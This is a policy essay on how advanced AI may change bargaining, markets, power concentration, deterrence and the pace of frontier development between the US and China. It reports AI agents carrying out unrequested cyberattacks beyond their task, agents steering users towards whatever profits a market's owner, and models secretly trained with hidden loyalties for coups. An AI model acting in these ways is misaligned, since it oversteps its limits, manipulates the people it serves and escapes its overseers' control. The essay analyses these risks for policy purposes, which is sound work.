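The two governments can set up the incident channel before they settle this argument. Agreeing on what triggers its use, naming who answers and sending regular test messages would take little effort and reveal few secrets. Binding limits first need a way to detect violations. Technical talks are a sensible place to develop one, for instance by working out how inspectors could check chips without copying the models on them. If the US government treats verification as a step towards global governance and keeps it off the agenda, neither government will learn whether limits could work.

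## Arguments about which arrangement will prevail

The US and Chinese governments are negotiating without knowing how more capable AI will change the balance between cooperation and rivalry. Economists, AI researchers and policy writers disagree about how it will. Some expect AI agents to settle more disputes by private agreement, or want governments to design markets that let them do so. Others expect competition to push people out of decisions, or a small group to take control. Some are more hopeful and think AI will improve people's judgement in time to avoid the worst outcomes.

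### Cheap bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people could settle disputes over noise or pollution themselves if bargaining cost nothing. For example, a workshop might earn 100 a day from a noisy machine that does harm worth 60 to a neighbour. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the workshop can buy permission for any price between 60 and 100. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the neighbour would pay at most 60 to stop it, and the workshop would refuse. The machine runs either way, because it earns 40 more than the harm it does. But if the neighbour has the right to quiet and reaching a deal costs 50 in time and legal fees, the workshop would have to spend at least 110 to earn 100, so the machine stays off and the gain of 40 is lost.

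If an AI agent could negotiate the same deal at a cost of 1, the deal would go ahead. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that bargaining costs come largely from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. Agents may soon do all of these very cheaply. The paper also expects agents to make new kinds of deal practical. A job applicant, for example, may be afraid to ask about maternity leave. If every applicant's agent asked every question the law permits, the employer would learn nothing about the applicant from that question.

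In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier applies the argument to public disputes. A delivery lorry's agent could pay a fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma, or take another route if that is cheaper. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could join together almost instantly and set a price for accepting it. Such quick organising is the most attractive part of the argument, because large groups often lose to a single company when each member has too little at stake to organise.

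Even when communication is easy, members of a large group may also gain by exaggerating how much they need to be paid. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three homeowners, who would accept payments of at least 10, 20 and 30. Krier suggests that each owner privately states a minimum, and that software turns these into one offer at a common price. If the price is the highest stated minimum, the developer pays 90 in total. If the third owner claims to need 45, the total becomes 135, and all three owners gain if the developer agrees. But if the developer's limit is 120, the exaggeration prevents a deal that everyone would have accepted at the honest price. Krier says that honesty would be the owners' best strategy, but this is true only if their answers can't raise the price they receive.

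*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) showed that when every member of a group has a veto and keeps private the minimum they would accept, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is worthwhile. A majority vote would remove the veto but force some owners to accept a deal they dislike. Krier's remedy is to tax owners on the price they claim. At 1% a year, someone who claimed $10 million would pay $100,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalise people who truly don't want to leave.

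Unequal wealth is a further difficulty. Suppose each of 20 households on a rich street asks for 1 to let a lorry pass, while each of 20 on a poor street asks for only 0.10 because it needs the money. The lorry driver takes the poor street and pays 2 in total instead of 20. Each household there would rather have the fumes with the payment than without it, but the fumes still go there because those households were poor to begin with. Krier accepts that society must decide who starts with which rights, and suggests free basic agents for people who can't afford one. In Project Deal, however, having an agent did not put people on equal terms, because those with the weaker model got worse prices.

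Easier bargaining can also harm people outside the deal. Landlords could form a coalition of 10,000 in seconds, just as residents could. Shahidi and colleagues describe a milder harm, in which AI makes job applications so easy to write that employers receive too many to read properly. They also distinguish agents that users bring to a market from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the market's owner lends to users as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent may steer its user towards whatever earns the owner most. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall.

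Krier would keep the state. Courts would still have to enforce the deals, and governments would have to stop people from making biological weapons, since nobody can bargain with an attacker who wants to cause a pandemic. Rulers are also hard to bargain with, because no higher authority can make them keep a promise. The argument is therefore most convincing for small, frequent disputes between a few parties under a working legal system, and much less convincing for disputes between two nuclear-armed states.

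### Designed markets

Private bargaining can go wrong in many ways, so the rules of the market matter. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies markets for AI agents by whether someone designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the wider economy. The table adds an example of each type.

| | Open to the wider economy | Largely sealed off |
|---|---|---|
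| Emerges without a plan | Agents buy and sell in ordinary markets | Agents trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is slow |
| Designed on purpose | Agents use a special currency that people can exchange for money within limits | Researchers test agents in a closed market |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, open market to emerge without a plan unless governments and companies act. An experiment in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) makes this plausible, because agents that needed energy to keep operating began to produce, exchange and negotiate without any economic instructions. The researchers created the scarcity that made trade useful, but real companies also have limited computing power and energy.

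The case for partly sealing a market is that AI agents can act faster than people can correct them. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. A special currency with limits on exchange could contain a similar crash among AI agents. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because its agents could never buy anything their owners wanted. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a seal is also hard to maintain, because each company gains from connecting its own agents to the wider economy, even if all the companies would be safer with some separation.

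They also propose auctions to reduce inequality. Every user would receive the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time or access to data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Equal budgets don't make up for differences between agents. Suppose Ann and Ben each buy ten hours of computing. Ann's agent can write three useful reports an hour, and Ben's can write one. Neither envies the other's ten hours, so the auction passes the test, but Ann gets 30 reports and Ben gets 10. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more cleverly and use what they buy more efficiently. An organiser could give Ben more currency, but would first have to measure how much worse his agent is, which would give Ben a reason to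 make it seem worse than it is.

The disclosure experiments support the claim that design matters, since the same models traded well or badly depending on what information they had about each other. But the experiments give less reason to trust whoever designs the market. RealPage also set rules for a market, and its rules favoured the landlords who paid for the software. The fairness of a designed market depends on how its designer is chosen and whether users can challenge the rules.

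### Competitive pressure

Even fair rules may not keep people involved if they cost too much. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling or any person planning it. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
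2. As AI improves, organisations that hand it more decisions outcompete those that keep people closely involved.
3. People earn less from work, so they have less to spend and less power to strike or boycott. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. Losses in one area make the others worse. For instance, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics.
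5. People eventually lose the ability to change course.

In the milder outcome, people remain rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

The second step is powerful because it can happen even if no cautious company changes its mind. Suppose companies that delegate heavily to AI start with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the others grow by 5%. After 20 years, the first group has about 62% of the market. But this assumes delegation carries no extra risk. If companies that delegate heavily had a 12.5% chance each year of going bankrupt because of an AI mistake, the two groups would grow equally fast on average, since 1.20 × 0.875 = 1.05.

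Human involvement is sometimes an advantage, as it was in the inventory experiment, but that advantage may shrink as AI improves. Laws that hold companies responsible for the harm their AI does can make delegation less attractive, but a company might still accept the risk if its competitors were in countries with weaker laws. In Mazarr's scenario, governments face the same pressure to delegate when their rivals let AI make strategic moves at machine speed.

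In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with almost no opposition, in which every feedback loop makes the problem worse. Jedlička argues that people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology they fear has arrived. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people may fail to coordinate because the companies and governments that benefit from AI can also influence public opinion and policy.

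Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, and public resistance to AI is already a political force. After the American elections of November 2026, the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy told Newsweek that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI" (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But resistance doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Facial recognition seems to have helped Chinese police prevent protests, and a government with more capable AI might suppress dissent more easily.

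The third step is also open to question. Retired people do little paid work but have considerable political influence in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still depend on younger workers, soldiers and officials, so there is not yet an example of a state that needs hardly anyone. The argument is more useful as a warning about incentives than as a forecast of their effects.

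### Concentration of power

A different fear is that someone will deliberately take control. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that the total research work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two are about equal, overall research effort would grow much faster.

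If research became ten times faster, a six-month lead in AI would equal five years of progress at the earlier speed. A country or company with that lead might gain new weapons or break into its rivals' computers. But a rival that was also speeding up could reach the same point six months later, so to keep its lead, the leader would have to use those months to stop the rival, or improve so much faster that the gap kept growing. Distillation could help the rival catch up sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be slower where it depends on physical experiments, which might delay new weapons more than new software.

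Power could also become concentrated within a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power has needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If a coup needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is about 12%. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to about 59%.

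Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: AI systems in the armed forces or government might be openly loyal to one leader, someone might secretly train them to serve a hidden master, or a small group might have the only access to the most capable models. They recommend rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable models for several institutions that can check one another.

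The argument depends on the plotters having AI that reliably obeys them. An AI system that follows the law, or that nobody can fully control, would be of little use to them. But a developer that can make AI obey its legitimate owners may also be able to make it obey an illegitimate one, so better control of AI would not remove the danger. Oversight by several institutions would help more. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Such wide availability conflicts with the aim of keeping dangerous capabilities away from the public. Giving courts, legislatures and independent auditors access to the best models, while restricting what everyone else can do with them, would address both problems better than a single controller or fully open release.

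### Could rivals deter a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states would act to stop a rival from building AI powerful enough to dominate them. They could sabotage its training with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Each state would therefore have reason not to try to build such AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

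The threat can work only if rivals notice the project in time, are able to damage it badly, and prefer the risk of war to the risk of domination. The leading state must also believe it will be safe if it holds back. Large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity, which makes the first two conditions plausible for projects that depend on large-scale computing.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, questions whether states could judge a rival's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Outsiders might not see a software breakthrough, and an ordinary project could look threatening. Suppose five of every 100 large projects are real bids for dominance. If intelligence agencies detect 80% of those and wrongly suspect 10% of the rest, they will raise 13 or 14 alarms, only four of them correct. A state that attacked after every alarm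 would be wrong about 70% of the time.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also criticise the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and an attack is relatively easy to recognise. A state trying to stop a bid for AI dominance would have to strike first, without a clear signal that the danger had become intolerable. The target might be able to move its work elsewhere, and might retaliate.

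Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. Fear of sabotage may be enough to make a government slow down, and small cyberattacks carry less risk than bombing. But that fear might also lead the government to hide its projects, which would make mistakes more likely. Payne's tournament is weak evidence about real states, but it shows how an accident can look like aggression to an opponent that already expects the worst. Inspections and a working incident channel would make deterrence safer, and if both sides trusted these measures enough, they might have less need to threaten each other with sabotage.

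### Better judgement

AI might help people make decisions, even as it makes those decisions harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend developing AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that people are already using them when progress speeds up. Human thinking would not speed up as much. If events had moved ten times as fast, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, believed that having to decide in 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice.

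Good forecasts could reduce conflicts that arise because each side thinks it will win. Agents could search for compromises that busy negotiators miss, and verification tools could help governments and companies keep their promises. Obadia (2026) makes a similar case in the plan for a research programme on agents that find partners, negotiate and verify agreements for people, at the British public research agency ARIA.

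The crux is whether these tools will be trustworthy and widely used before the hardest decisions arrive. Several things would have to exist first:

- Forecasting tools would need long public records. If a tool claims to be 90% confident but is right only 80% of the time, 100 forecasts would usually reveal the problem, but ten would not. Wars and coups are too rare to provide such a record, so success at forecasting elections or prices may not carry over.
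- Negotiation tools would need a secure way to check private figures. The AI mediator in the disclosure experiments did well partly because the researchers gave it the true values. Agents would also need verified identities, so that one cheater couldn't pose as a thousand different people.
- Monitoring tools would have to reveal whether someone is breaking an agreement without exposing unrelated secrets. For limits on AI training, this would include tamper-resistant records from chips.
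- Institutions would need staff who can use the tools without simply deferring to them, which was a problem in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

Some of this work is already possible. The Habermas Machine produced statements that people who disagreed preferred to those of amateur mediators, and keeping a record of forecasts doesn't require superhuman AI. But a company can earn more by selling a negotiating advantage to one side than by giving both sides the same fair mediator. Public funding could therefore make the biggest difference to tools that benefit everyone a little, such as verification.

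Better judgement also can't settle conflicts over what people want. If a company profits from a risk that falls mostly on others, a more accurate forecast may only help it profit more. Tools that let outsiders detect the risk and hold the company responsible would do more good than tools that only advise the company.

### A current test: slowing AI development

Each company building the most advanced AI may prefer that everyone slow down, but fear losing its position if it slows down alone. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task.

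In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause but set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training an advanced model or started using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
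3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. The law would moderate how quickly AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The waiting period is the most original idea. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of AI a year, each built with help from the one before, and a 60-day wait would allow six, however quickly AI learned to build its successors. Companies could still use older models during the wait or make each generation a larger improvement, so the rule would limit the number of generations more strictly than the size of each improvement. It would also need a clear test of when a model is "much more capable", since a company could otherwise avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement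 into several small ones.

Anthropic would wait 90 days under a common rule, but alone it has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the difference highlights the pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. This behavior is expected in a stag hunt, but the company could also be asking for a rule that it doesn't expect to face. Anthropic did make a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in that time.

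Amodei argues that voluntary restraint isn't enough on its own because one company that defects can endanger the public. If six companies each had an independent 95% chance of keeping a promise, there would be a 74% chance that all six kept it. Amodei also believes in a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, which leads competitors to copy them. This may work for practices that make a company more attractive, but is less likely to work for a long delay that gives competitors time to overtake the company.

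Other industry leaders support some form of limit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want companies to prove their safeguards before going further. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but the United States had passed no new law.

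David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Sacks argues that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make small custom models can't. If testing cost $5 million a model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it to test one model, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Licensing could also give established companies influence over who may compete with them.

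This criticism is strong against expensive tests that apply to everyone but weaker against rules that cover only the most advanced models. Amodei's proposals are for frontier AI, so their effect on start-ups would depend on where the law sets the threshold. A high threshold would protect small companies, though VandeHei and Allen note that small models can also be dangerous if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

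The waiting period would affect the leading company most, which makes it an odd way to protect that company. A limit on the pace of the whole industry is more suspicious, because it could preserve the companies' current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is pushing companies towards harmful choices but doesn't want Amodei or the industry to set the pace. Karpf also observes that Anthropic is winning the race. These objections support giving the decision to a regulator that the companies don't control, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule.

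Government involvement would also solve a legal problem. Competitors who privately agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, as landlords using RealPage allegedly did. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. A delay hurts customers, as a cartel does, but the public may gain if the extra time prevents a disaster. A public authority is better placed than the companies to judge whether that benefit justifies the delay.

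Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a law regulating AI. Stanton reports that the policy scholar Steven Cohen still expects President Trump to veto one, while Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Amodei would combine domestic limits with tighter controls on China's access to chips, data centres and American models. This could reduce the fear that China would catch up while American companies waited. But, like the existing export controls, it could make a later agreement with China harder to verify.
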